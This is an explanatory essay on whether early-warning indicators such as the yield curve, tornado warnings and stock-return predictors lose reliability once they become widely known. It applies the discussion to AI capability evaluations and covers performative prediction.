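# Do early-warning indicators stop working once everyone watches them? Evidence from economics and the case of AI capability jumps

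## What an early-warning indicator is and how its reliability is measured

An early-warning indicator, or leading indicator, is a measurement that tends to change before the event people want to predict. A famous example in economics is the yield curve, which compares the interest rates on short-term and long-term government bonds. Long-term rates are normally higher. When they fall below short-term rates, the curve has "inverted", and American recessions have usually followed. Campbell Harvey, a finance professor at Duke University, proposed the signal in a 1986 doctoral thesis but has at times doubted it since, partly because so many people now know about it. He told an interviewer there is an adage that "once a signal for forecasting becomes popular it stops working". The Capital Spectator's *Is The Yield Curve A Reliable Predictor Of Recession?* reports the remark and his explanation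 that people know the curve's track record, so an inversion makes them more cautious and growth slows.

That explanation is less simple than the adage, because firms' caution could have opposite effects. Cautious firms could cause the recession that the curve predicted, which would make the signal look more reliable. Or they could enter the slowdown with less debt and fewer rash projects, and so prevent a recession. Woods and Ma noted in *Are we saying goodbye to the flawless record of this recession predictor?* (2024) that no recession had come by October 2024, two years after the inversion. That single case cannot establish whether the attention made the signal less reliable.

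The publication effect is the part of an indicator's loss of reliability that occurs because people learn about the indicator. Whether indicators lose reliability this way also matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because AI companies rely on tests for early notice of dangerous abilities in their systems. Answering this question requires a way to measure reliability.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

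Most indicators are numbers that rise and fall, so whoever uses one must choose an alarm threshold, the value at which a reading counts as an alarm. The user must also decide how soon the event has to follow for the alarm to count as correct. In *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998)EOF treated a threshold crossing in a country's exports, for example, as a warning of a currency crisis within 24 months.

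After those two choices, every period falls into one of four categories. Suppose 10 of 100 periods have an event. The indicator gives an alarm before 8 of the 10 events and in 9 of the 90 quiet periods.

| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| No alarm | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The hit rate is the share of events preceded by an alarm, in this example 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of quiet periods with an alarm, here 9 of 90, or 10%. Precision is the share of alarms followed by an event, here 8 of 17, or 47%. The base rate is the share of all periods with an event, here 10 of 100, or 10%.

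Precision matters most to someone who has just heard an alarm. An indicator can carry a good deal of information even when most of its alarms are false. At 47% precision, an alarm in this example raises the chance of an event well above the initial 10%, and a silent period lowers it to about 2.4% (2 in 83). Paul Samuelson's joke that the stock market had predicted "nine out of the past five recessions", quoted in Haver Analytics' *Composite Index Of Leading Indicators* (2023), describes a hit rate of 100% and a precision of 56%, which many forecasters would accept.

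Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If *h* is the hit rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *b* the base rate, then

precision = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If the indicator still catches 80% of events and gives false alarms in 10% of quiet periods, but events occur in 2% of periods instead of 10%, its precision falls from 47% to 14%. It distinguishes the two kinds of period as well as before, but there are more quiet periods in which it can give a false alarm.

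Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of reliability when events are rare, as some tornado forecasts from 1884 show. According to *Finley Tornados*, a page from the Australian weather-research centre CAWCR, a forecaster named Finley was right in 96.6% of his 2,803 forecasts. A critic replied that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. But Finley had correctly forecast 28 of the 51 tornadoes, while always forecasting "no tornado" would have missed all 51. Similarly, the indicator in the 100-period example is right in 89 periods, while an indicator that never gave a warning would be right in 90.

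Weather researchers distinguish the false-alarm *rate* from the false-alarm *ratio*, which is the share of alarms that no event followed, but the two are easily confused. In the example, the rate is 10% and the ratio is 53%. *Corrigendum* (2009), a correction in *Weather and Forecasting*, surveyed 26 articles using these terms and found 10 of them inconsistent with the accepted definitions. *False alarms and close calls* gives a "false alarm rate" of 0.76 for American tornado warnings in 2003, but this is the ratio, because it means that no tornado followed about three in four warnings.

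Indicators vary widely on these measures. *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* (Edison, 2000), a US Federal Reserve study, tested 14 indicators on 70 currency crises in 20 countries between 1970 and 1995. Precision was 59% for the real exchange rate (the exchange rate adjusted for prices) and 8% for the ratio of lending to deposit interest rates. The ranking depended on what counted as a hit. The real exchange rate ranked first when Edison compared good and bad signals month by month, but exports ranked first when she checked only whether an indicator had signalled at least once in the two years before each crisis.

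An alarm also has to come at a useful time. Lead time is the interval between the alarm and the event. For banking crises, *Improving EWIs for banking crises* (Drehmann and Juselius, 2012) sets a minimum lead time of one year, because data arrive late and banks need about a year to comply with higher capital requirements. It sets a maximum of five years, because a regulator who acts too early in a boom faces resistance from people who are making money and insist that this time is different. The final version of the paper, *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013), found that the gap between the credit-to-GDP ratio and its long-run trend was the best indicator at long horizons, while the burden of debt payments was the best close to the crisis.

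### What a different threshold does

None of these figures belongs to the indicator alone, because the user can move the alarm threshold. A stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms and more missed events, and a looser one does the reverse. For the 100-period example, the choices might look like this:

| Alarm threshold | Events caught (of 10) | False alarms (of 90) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
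|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5 | 2 | 50% | 2% | 71% |
| Middle | 8 | 9 | 80% | 10% | 47% |
| Loose | 9 | 27 | 90% | 30% | 25% |

The ROC curve plots an indicator's hit rate against its false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The Bank for International Settlements' *Evaluating EWIs with the AUC* (2014) explains how the area under this curve summarizes an indicator's quality, whatever threshold its user prefers. The area is 0.5 for an indicator no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. Connecting the three settings above with straight lines gives an area of about 0.89.

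Which threshold to choose depends on what the errors cost. Say that acting on an alarm costs one unit each time. Going from the strict to the middle setting brings 10 more alarms and catches three more events, so it pays if timely action averts a loss of more than 3.3 units per event. Going on to the loose setting brings 19 more alarms for one more event, and the loss averted would have to exceed 19 units. Drehmann and Juselius derive the general rule. The best threshold is at the point on the curve where

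slope = ((1 − *b*) / *b*) × cost of acting / (loss averted − cost of acting).

The slope is the gain in hit rate for each extra point of false-alarm rate. The first factor is 9 when the base rate is 10% and 49 when it is 2%, so the threshold should be stricter for rarer events, unless they are also much more damaging. Policymakers seldom know how much harm a missed event or a false alarm would do.

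The US National Weather Service abruptly changed its tornado warnings in 2012, and the effect was much like moving from one row of the table to another. Its forecasters had faced calls to cut false alarms after the tornadoes of spring 2011, particularly the one that struck Joplin, Missouri. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, found that false alarms became rarer, but the share of tornadoes with a warning in advance fell from about 70% in 2011 to about 50% in 2013–2016. The average lead time of those warnings fell from 18.8 minutes in 1986–2011 to 15.6 minutes afterwards. Some of that drop occurred because forecasters also shortened the usual length of a warning from 45 minutes to 30.

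Brooks and Correia conclude that the forecasters were as skilful as before but had become more reluctant to warn. Because the records do not show how many harmless storms forecasters considered and let pass, they estimated skill by assuming that one in ten of the situations considered produced a tornado. They report that changing this figure alters the numbers but not the pattern. Someone who looked only at the hit rate would have thought the warnings had got worse. It is easy to make the same mistake about an indicator that has become famous, so a claim that it has decayed needs to be based on both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

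### Five stages in the life of an indicator

"Popular" in Harvey's adage can describe an indicator at any of several stages. Once it is published, people may watch it, then believe it, then act on it. At some point a regulator or an employer may attach rewards or penalties to its readings. Not every indicator goes through all of these stages, and each stage can make an indicator less reliable in a different way.

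Publishing an indicator doesn't by itself change anyone's behaviour. Harvey recalled in Advisor Perspectives' *The Inverted Yield Curve* (2019) that nobody paid attention to him after his dissertation. But researchers tend to publish the indicators that did well on past data, and some of those did well by luck, so their record will get worse even if no one reads the paper.

Once people watch an indicator, some complain about it, and whoever runs it may respond by moving the threshold, as the Weather Service seems to have done. The hit rate then changes even though the underlying information is the same.

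When investors believe in an indicator, their expectations change, and so do prices. Investors who see an inverted yield curve as a sign of recession will trade bonds on that view. Because the curve is made of bond yields, it starts to reflect their belief in it as an indicator. If a signal predicts an investment's return, trading on it can also use up the profit that made the signal worth following.

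People who act on a warning can change whether the event happens. Harvey suggested in a Duke Today interview (2019) that his model might have become causal, because firms that noticed an inversion were cutting investment and hiring. Five years later, Ma reported in *The tail wags the dog* (2024) that Harvey was calling the curve a "causal mechanism" and arguing that the caution might spare the economy a hard landing. A correct alarm counts in the table as a false one if people prevent the event, and a baseless alarm counts as a hit if their reaction causes it.

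Rewards and penalties give people a motive for gaming, which means changing an indicator's reading without a matching change in the thing it measures. Nobody's bonus depends on the slope of the yield curve, but a company that must delay a product when a test score gets too high has a reason to game the test. If it does, the test will probably fail to give a warning before a real event. The hit rate would then fall, with no rise in false alarms to reveal the problem.

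### The AI terms

In AI, a model is the trained program that answers questions or carries out tasks, and a developer is the company that trains it. Models typically learn their abilities in training, rather than having developers write them line by line. In *An early warning system for novel AI risks*, an article from the developer Google DeepMind, Shevlane (2023) warned that these abilities could come to include skill at cyberattacks or at designing weapons. Developers and outside researchers therefore test models to find out what they can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models with each other and over time.

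A capability jump is a rise in what AI systems can do that is much faster than the earlier trend. Experts disagree about how sudden such a rise could be. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, describes one camp that expects smaller, visible advances to come before any large one. Another camp thinks AI that can automate AI research could compress years of progress into months or weeks, possibly inside a company before outsiders notice. Some apparent jumps may also come from the scoring, because marking answers only as right or wrong can produce a leap where a finer measure shows steady improvement.

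A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards or a pause. Most developers' safety policies contain such levels, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. An alarm threshold should be set below the capability threshold. Google DeepMind (2024) planned "early warning evaluations" on this principle, frequent enough to give notice before a model reached a critical level. The lead time is the time models take to get from the alarm threshold to the capability threshold. A large enough capability jump could carry a model past both thresholds between one test and the next, leaving no lead time.

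About three decades passed between Harvey's thesis on the yield curve and his remark that firms were acting on it, and the early record shows how the indicator performed when few people paid attention to it. Google DeepMind's tests have no such baseline, because the 2024 plan tied them to security measures and limits on deployment from the start. The record of AI forecasting is also thin. Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, found no resolved forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people) that could be used to check anyone's calibration. Hit rates before and after publicity therefore can't be compared for the largest jumps that people worry about, and much of the evidence on how publicity affects a warning has to come from fields with longer records.

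## Separating the effect of publication from ordinary statistical decay

Even in fields with long records, a fall in an indicator's reliability after publication doesn't prove that publication caused it. If researchers chose the indicator from many candidates, its original record may have been partly luck, and that alone can produce a large fall.

Suppose researchers test 1,000 worthless indicators on eight yes-or-no predictions each, and every prediction is effectively a coin flip. The chance of getting all eight right is 1 in 256, so about four of the 1,000 will have a perfect record. Anyone who sees only those four will think they are excellent, but each will get about four of its next eight predictions right.

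Real searches find both good indicators and lucky ones. Say that 10 of the 1,000 indicators are right 90% of the time and the other 990 are still coin flips. About four of the good ones will have a perfect record, and so will about four of the worthless ones. On later calls, this group of eight will be right about 71% of the time. Even the good indicators in it will fall from 100% to 90%, because their perfect record was partly luck. Extreme results are usually followed by more ordinary ones, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

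The thing that an indicator measures can also change. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, set out the two causes of decay formally. In words, their result is

expected decay = average luck in the original record + average loss of true predictive power.

The second term includes any publication effect, along with everything else that has changed since the discovery. To measure the publication effect, researchers have to separate it from both luck and those other changes.

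### The recession index that missed 1990

A recession index from the late 1980s shows how much damage the other changes can do. *A Procedure for Predicting Recessions with Leading Indicators* (Stock and Watson, 1993) describes how Stock and Watson chose seven indicators from a list of 55 and fitted a model to data from 1959 to September 1988. From May 1989 they released a monthly estimate of the probability of a recession six months ahead. At first, the errors in the model's growth forecasts were about half as large as in the data used to build it. A recession began after the economy peaked in July 1990. Using data through June, the model had put the probability of recession at only 5% for each month from August 1990 to February 1991.

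Stock and Watson tested several explanations. Neither changing the definition of a recession nor using revised data made much difference to the forecasts. Simpler models with the same seven indicators did about as badly, so the original model's complexity was probably not the cause. The problem was the choice of indicators. Several of them tracked interest rates, which had strongly signaled earlier recessions because those had followed tight monetary policy. Policy was much less tight in 1990, and the downturn came with a sharp drop in consumer confidence and uncertainty about a possible war in the Persian Gulf. Almost all the 45 indicators that Stock and Watson examined did poorly.

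With hindsight, they found seven indicators that would have put the probability of recession between 84% and 92% in the summer and early autumn of 1990, but the same seven would have given hardly any warning of the recessions of 1969 and 1974. Stock and Watson (2003), in *How Did Leading Indicator Forecasts Perform During the 2001 Recession?*, found that building permits and consumer confidence, which had fallen sharply around the 1990 recession, stayed strong well into the 2001 one. Averaging the forecasts from all their indicators helped only modestly, with squared errors about 5% smaller than those of a forecast based on past growth alone.

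Publicity is an unlikely explanation for the miss in 1990. The index had been public for only 14 months, and most other indicators failed too, whether or not Stock and Watson had included them in the index. Still, the index's record can't rule publicity out. No recession began in the roughly eight months between the end of the original data and the first public release, so the index was never tested on a new recession before it became public.

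### How trading removes a predicted profit

Stock-return predictors allow a much better test, because there are hundreds of them and each produces a new result every month. A predictor is a company characteristic, such as slow asset growth, that has tended to precede higher returns. Researchers usually measure its strength with a long-short portfolio. They buy the shares that the predictor ranks highest and sell short those it ranks lowest, which means selling borrowed shares and hoping to buy them back for less. The difference between the two groups' returns is the profit from trading on the predictor.

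Suppose a predictor picks out shares that cost $100 today and will cost $102 in a month. While few people know about the predictor, a buyer earns 2%. Once many people know, they buy immediately and push up today's price. If trading costs 50 cents a share, they stop buying at about $101.50, because the remaining gain would only cover that cost. The share still reaches $102, so the prediction was correct, but most of the rise now happens as soon as the predictor picks out the share, and the return over the following month shrinks from 2% to about 0.5%.

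The remaining profit therefore depends on trading costs. Decay should be smaller among shares that are expensive to buy and sell, or whose prices swing widely for company-specific reasons. Investors can lose a lot of money on these volatile shares even if the predictor is right on average, so they bet less and close less of the gap.

### Before and after publication

The best-known attempt to measure this effect uses the delay between research and publication. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, collected 97 predictors from 80 studies and divided each one's history into three periods.

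| Period | Average length | Average long-short return per month |
|---|---|---|
| Data used in the original study | 323 months | 0.58% |
| After those data end, before publication | 56 months | 0.40% |
| After publication (up to 2013) | 156 months | 0.26% |

Returns were 26% lower after the original data ended and 58% lower after publication. These headline estimates differ slightly from the simple averages because they come from a regression that compares each predictor with its own past. The luck that helped a predictor get selected should disappear as soon as the original data end. McLean and Pontiff therefore use the 26% to estimate the effect of luck, and attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to investors learning about the predictor from its publication.

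They call the 26% an upper bound on luck because some investors read drafts before a journal prints them. Any trading by those investors lowers returns before publication, and the 26% includes that loss. Trading volume in the relevant shares had in fact already risen by then. The timing also suggests that luck wasn't the whole of it. Luck should vanish at once, but in the first 12 months after the original data ended, returns were about as high as before. (Estimates for such short periods are noisy.)

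If luck explains at most 26%, the publication effect should be at least 32 points. But this lower bound allows only for luck, not for gradual decline. The months after publication are further from the original data, so a predictor that was already weakening would have weakened more by then, and the subtraction would count that extra loss as an effect of publication. McLean and Pontiff partly addressed this by comparing predictors within the same month, which removes any change that affected all of them equally. Returns after publication were still 53% lower than in the original data, but this comparison can't remove a decline that depends on each predictor's age.

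Their evidence on trading is more persuasive than the subtraction, since luck can't account for it. Short sellers had always preferred the shares that a predictor ranked low to those it ranked high. The gap in short interest was 0.14% of outstanding shares in the original data and roughly tripled after publication. Before publication, a predictor's returns also moved with those of other unpublished predictors. Afterwards that link nearly disappeared, and the returns moved with those of other published predictors instead, as one would expect if the same funds had begun trading on all of them.

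Returns after publication were also higher in portfolios of shares that were costly to trade, especially those with large company-specific price swings. That fits the trading explanation, although such portfolios tended to earn higher returns before publication too. McLean and Pontiff suggest that some investors knew about the predictors before publication and had traded away more of the profit where trading was cheap.

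### Signals that nobody published

If publication caused most of the decline in published predictors, similar unpublished signals should have declined less. To build a comparison group, Chen and colleagues combined 242 variables, nearly all from company accounts, into about 29,000 ratios. For each of about 200 published predictors, they kept the ratios whose average return over the years covered by the original study was at least twice its standard error. About 6,000 ratios passed this test, while fewer than 1,500 would have passed by chance alone.

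After the original years, the published predictors kept 53% of their returns and the mined signals kept 51%.

Chen and colleagues ran the same search on 3,160 portfolios built from useless information, the letters in ticker symbols (the abbreviations under which shares trade). The best of these had also looked good in the original years, but afterwards their returns were about zero, as happens when the selected portfolios did well only by chance. The accounting ratios came from a search almost ten times as large but lost only half their returns, so many of them must have contained real information, and the quality of the candidates mattered more than the number tried.

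The match between 53% and 51% doesn't rule out a publication effect. No journal had published the mined signals, but company accounts are public, and hedge funds could have run the same kind of search. Many of the signals also rested on ideas that academics published later, sometimes decades later, such as the tendency of companies that invest heavily to have lower returns. A fund that read those later papers would have traded on the mined signals too. Chen and colleagues checked for overlap by separating out mined signals that moved closely with predictors from existing research. Signals with little overlap and strong original records still did about as well as the published predictors. But the check covered only predictors whose original data ended by the same date, so it couldn't detect overlap with later discoveries.

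Most of the loss seems to have come from a real change in the market after 2004, not from luck in the original data. The strongest groups of ratios in data from 1963 to 1980 lost nothing, on average, between 1981 and 2004, but their returns then fell to about 40% of the original level. If luck had been the main problem, the loss would have appeared in 1981. Published predictors also weakened after 2004. When Chen and colleagues allowed for lower returns in that period, the estimated loss from simply moving outside the original data fell from 42% to about zero, with a margin of error of nearly 30 points either way.

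The two papers report fairly similar losses. In one of Chen and colleagues' regressions, predictors that the original papers didn't explain as a reward for risk lost 25% after the original data ended and a further 21 percentage points after publication. The dispute is over the cause. The comparison with mined signals weakens the case that an individual article makes much difference, but not the case that trading erodes known signals, because investors may have been trading on both groups.

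### The general fall in returns

Later work puts more weight on the general decline. *Zeroing In on the Expected Returns of Anomalies* reproduces the fall of roughly 50% after publication, but finds a fall of 72% when it counts only the months since 2005, or 93% after trading costs. *What Useful Alphas?* (2026) puts the median predictor's return since 2005 at about 0.19% a month across all shares and 0.07% among the large companies that make up 90% of the market's value. Returns shrank this way whether or not a predictor had appeared in a journal by then.

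Cheaper trading is a plausible cause of the decay. LeCompte's *Why Stock Anomaly Returns Fade* reports that Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues studied 204 predictors in 2024 and linked 61% of the decay to shares becoming easier to trade. They gave publication a smaller role. The most important change was that American exchanges began quoting prices in cents instead of fractions of a dollar, which made small trades cheaper. In the example above, cutting the cost of a trade from 50 cents to 5 would remove most of the remaining profit even if no new investor learned of the predictor. Publication and cheap trading also reinforce each other, because investors who learn of a price gap can profit from it only if trading on it costs less than it earns.

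Other researchers still attribute much of the decay to luck. Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, found that the year of publication alone explained 30% of the variation in how much predictors decayed, with more recently published predictors decaying more. This could be because investors now react faster, or because researchers now search harder and find more flukes. Falck, Rej and Thesmar lean towards the second explanation, because signs of overfitting (tuning a signal too closely to past data) added much more explanatory power than measures of how easy a predictor was to trade on.

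Jacobs and Müller (2020), in *Anomalies Across the Globe*, tested 241 predictors in 39 stock markets and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. They conclude that most predictors reflect real mispricing, and that barriers to trading may have preserved it elsewhere. *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (2026) cites similar evidence that most of 153 predictors held up in tests across 93 countries. These results count against the idea that the predictors were mostly flukes, but they are less helpful in explaining the American decline. Researchers found most of these predictors in American data, so any luck from selection would have inflated mainly the American record. The switch to prices in cents, which could also have contributed to the decline, happened in the United States too.

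A predictor that still works after publication may also be hard to use. Gonçalves, Loudis and Ogden (2025), in *Out-of-Sample Alphas Post-Publication*, found that published predictors still earned more, on average, than their exposure to the overall market would explain. But the average gain was close to zero when investors used only data from before publication to decide how heavily to rely on each predictor. Choosing an alarm threshold for an early-warning indicator poses a similar problem, since the best threshold in old data may be a poor one later.

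The case that investors trade away known profits is strong, but McLean and Pontiff's 32-point estimate is too uncertain to treat as a minimum for the effect of publication itself. Some of that loss would probably have happened even if the signals had never been published, because trading became cheaper and rivals could have found the signals themselves.

### Why the trading effect needs a price

Trading can make a stock-return predictor stop working because the predictor forecasts a gap between today's price and a later one, and buying closes that gap. Investors who trust a recession indicator may sell shares, and share prices may then fall sooner, but selling doesn't remove the recession the way buying removes a price gap. Trading in an AI company's shares doesn't remove an ability from its next model either.

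If a test score reliably rises before capability jumps, and everyone knows this, the odds in a betting market on whether a jump will occur within a year will already reflect the score. Nobody could then make easy money by betting on it, but the score would still give just as much warning. A 58% fall in trading profits is therefore not an estimate of how much reliability a famous recession indicator or AI test will lose.

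Luck and changes in the system can also affect recession indicators and AI tests, and their effects are harder to measure when events are rare. An indicator could get eight recessions right by luck, so the yield curve's record should be treated with caution because it covers few recessions. An AI test based on how earlier models improved could miss a jump that came from a new training method, much as Stock and Watson's index missed a recession with an unfamiliar cause. To isolate the effect of publicity, researchers would need to see several events after an indicator was discovered but before it became well known. McLean and Pontiff had an average of 56 months of such data for each of 97 predictors, but a period that short would usually contain at most one recession.

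## Warnings that change the event they predict

People who act on a warning can change whether the predicted event happens, whereas investors who trade on a stock predictor change a price. A warning is self-defeating if it leads people to prevent or soften the event, so that the warning looks false afterwards, and self-fulfilling if it helps cause the event. Harvey has suggested at different times that the yield curve could be either.

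The classic self-fulfilling case is a bank run. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) imagined a flourishing bank in 1932 that was rumoured to be insolvent. So many depositors believed the rumour and withdrew their money that the bank failed. By contrast, predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. Merton's definition requires the original claim to be false, but whoever spread the rumour can still cite the collapse as proof that they were right.

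Merton mentioned the opposite case only in a footnote, where he called it the "suicidal prophecy". Many warnings fall outside his strict definition because they are already partly right when they are made. For example, a bank may already be weak when a rumour about it starts, and the rumour then makes it weaker.

### How responses change the record

Suppose the indicator in the earlier 100-period example becomes famous, and people who respond to its alarms prevent four of the eight events it caught. Or suppose the alarms frighten people into causing an event in three of the nine periods that had false alarms.

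| | Nobody responds | Responses avert 4 events | Alarms cause 3 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm, then event | 8 | 4 | 11 |
| Alarm, no event | 9 | 13 | 6 |
| Event without alarm | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| No alarm, no event | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 67% | 85% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 14% | 7% |
| Precision | 47% | 24% | 65% |

When people respond to alarms and avert the events, the indicator looks worse on all three measures, even though it gave the same alarms in the same periods and did a great deal of good. If people averted all eight events it warned of, its hit rate would be zero, because only the two events it missed would remain. The indicator looks better on all three measures if its alarms cause events, even though it is then doing harm.

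Averted events lower the hit rate and raise the false-alarm rate, just as a real loss of information does. Checking both rates therefore doesn't solve the problem here, although it did for the tornado warnings.

The record can also stay the same when warnings change events. If responses avert four events and alarms cause four others, the table still shows 8 hits, 9 false alarms and 2 misses, as it did before publication. Someone comparing the two records would conclude that publicity had made no difference, even though the alarms had changed the outcome of eight periods.

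### Whether a public forecast can still be right

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces the worry that people's reactions make public forecasts unreliable to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them false. But two papers from 1954 described cases in which a forecaster who understands the reaction can allow for it in advance. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) used the example of a commodity market, and Herbert Simon's paper used election polls.

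Say that a banking crisis has a 60% chance of happening next year if the forecaster announces that there is no risk. Any higher forecast leads banks to take precautions, and each percentage point in the forecast lowers the chance by half a point. If the forecaster announces a probability *p*, then

chance of a crisis = 0.6 − 0.5*p*.

Announcing 60% lowers the chance to 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the forecast is wrong. Announcing 40% lowers the chance to 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, so the forecast is right after everyone has reacted. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point.

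If the chance of the event changes continuously with the forecast, without sudden jumps, at least one forecast is a fixed point, meaning it is exactly right once announced. A forecast of 0% can't be too high and one of 100% can't be too low, so as the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, it must at some point equal the chance it produces. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this argument to several quantities at once, and both 1954 papers relied on it.

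Finding a correct forecast is much harder than knowing that one exists. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know every equation in the model, including how far people will believe the forecast. If banks trusted the forecaster less, so that announcing a probability *p* made the chance of a crisis 0.6 − 0.2*p*, the correct announcement would be 50%. If the forecaster still announced 40%, crises would occur 52% of the time.

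Palacio-Vera's own model leaves more room for correct public forecasts in some cases, because people in it learn from their mistakes. Some do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers who avoid a road they expect to be crowded. Others do what they expect everyone else to do, like depositors in a bank run. If there are enough contrarians, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people will believe it. If everyone imitates and everyone believes the forecaster, a public forecast can come true even where nobody could have made a correct private one. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, reached a more pessimistic result for a whole economy under uncertainty, where a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

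Even the direction of the reaction can be unclear. Researchers have studied for decades whether voters shift toward the party that is ahead or the one behind, and *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910* describes the question as still in dispute.

### Why a yes-or-no alarm may have no correct value

The fixed-point argument fails for an alarm that is either on or off. Suppose an alarm means that a crisis is more likely than not, and banks react to it as they would to a forecast of 100% and to silence as they would to a forecast of 0%. By the formula above, the chance of a crisis is then 10% after an alarm and 60% after silence, so both signals are wrong. A forecast of 40% would have been right, but the forecaster can't give one with an on-off alarm.

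A numerical forecast has the same problem if the response is all-or-nothing. Suppose a regulator steps in whenever the forecast reaches 30%, and that intervention cuts the chance of a crisis from 60% to 10%. Any forecast of 30% or more is then too high, and any lower forecast is too low.

Perdomo showed that forecasters can get around such jumps by adding some randomness. In this example, the forecaster could announce 29.9% four times in ten and 30% the other six. Crises would follow 60% of the lower announcements and 10% of the higher ones, or 30% overall. Anyone who rounded the forecasts to whole percentages would find them perfectly calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as the forecasts imply. Perdomo proved that forecasters can achieve this kind of calibration however abruptly people respond, and that they can learn to do so from data.

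But forecasts whose probabilities match the observed frequencies may still give people little or no warning. Every announcement in the example rounds to 30%, so the forecasts don't help anyone distinguish years with a crisis from years without one. Perdomo constructed a case in which forecasts pass every calibration test in a very broad class and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

### Learning from outcomes that the forecast has changed

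Forecasters seldom know in advance how people will react, so they usually revise their forecasts after seeing what happened. In the banking example, a forecaster who starts at 60% sees crises 30% of the time and announces 30% next. Crises then occur 45% of the time, so the next forecast is 45%, followed by 37.5% and 41.25%. Each error is half as large as the last, and the forecasts settle at 40%.

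A stronger reaction can prevent this. If the chance of a crisis were 0.95 − 1.2*p*, or zero where that is negative, the correct forecast would be about 43%. But a forecaster who started at 50% and kept revising would overshoot by more each time, until the forecast alternated between 0% and 95%. The chance of a crisis would then be 95% after a forecast of 0%, and zero after a forecast of 95%.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave a general account of this process for machine learning. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Let θ stand for the settings of a predictive model, and D(θ) for the pattern of cases and outcomes that appears when people act on that model's predictions. The loss is a penalty for wrong predictions, such as the squared error. Then

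performative risk of θ = average loss of model θ on data from D(θ).

A model is performatively stable if, on the data that results from its use, no other model would have a lower average loss. Retraining a stable model on that data leaves it unchanged. In the banking example, 40% is the stable forecast.

A stable forecast isn't always the most accurate one. In the banking example, announcing a 42.5% chance of a crisis lowers the actual chance to 38.75%, so the forecast is slightly too high. But its average squared error is 0.2388, compared with 0.2400 for the honest, stable forecast of 40%, because moving the chance further from 50% makes the outcome a little easier to predict. Rewarding forecasters for accuracy can therefore give them a reason to exaggerate.

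Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and the data don't change too much when the model changes. They measure the size of the reaction by a number ε, which must satisfy

distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) ≤ ε × distance between θ and θ′

for every pair of models. In the two banking examples, ε is 0.5 and 1.2. If the reaction is too strong, retraining can fail to settle, as it does in the second example. *Performative Prediction* also includes an experiment that started from real data, but its authors had to model people's reactions instead of observing them.

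A later paper, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), proves that a broad class of learning algorithms reaches stability without any such limit on the reaction. These algorithms update as they go and do nearly as well as the best fixed rule chosen in hindsight.

*Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) suggests that even an honest forecaster may produce biased forecasts when a policymaker reacts to them. A forecaster who knows exactly how the policymaker will react can fully correct for the reaction. If the reaction is uncertain, the forecast that minimises the expected error is generally biased, because the forecaster accepts some bias in exchange for a more predictable outcome.

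The 2020 framework assumes that people always react to the same model in the same way. This is its most doubtful assumption for a famous indicator, because people's trust changes. They may respond more strongly as the indicator becomes well known, and less strongly after several apparent false alarms, some of which may have been events they averted. The correct forecast would then keep changing.

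A hospital example shows how retraining can go wrong. Suppose a hospital's risk score gives 100 patients a 40% chance of a dangerous infection, and doctors treat anyone whose risk is above 30%. Treatment halves the risk, so 20 of the patients fall ill instead of 40. The score now appears to have been twice as high as it should have been. If the hospital retrains it on these results, the score will put similar patients at 20%. Doctors won't treat them, and 40 in every 100 will fall ill.

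We can resolve this by specifying what the score should predict. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) defines the effect of a decision tool by comparing outcomes when people use it with outcomes when they don't. The 40% estimate was a correct prediction of what would happen without the score, which is the number doctors need when deciding whether to treat. It looks wrong only when compared with what actually happened.

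### When an authority relies on the warning

A central bank that acts on a good indicator can make it look worthless. Woodford (1994), in *Nonstandard Indicators for Monetary Policy*, shows this with a model in which

inflation = *s* + *u* + random surprises,

where *s* is the indicator and *u* is the effect of the bank's policy. To keep inflation steady, the bank sets *u* = −*s*. When the indicator points to three extra points of inflation, the bank tightens policy by just enough to remove them. Only the surprises remain, and a statistician who looks for a link between the indicator and later inflation will find none. But if the bank took the statistician's advice and ignored the indicator, the inflation would come back.

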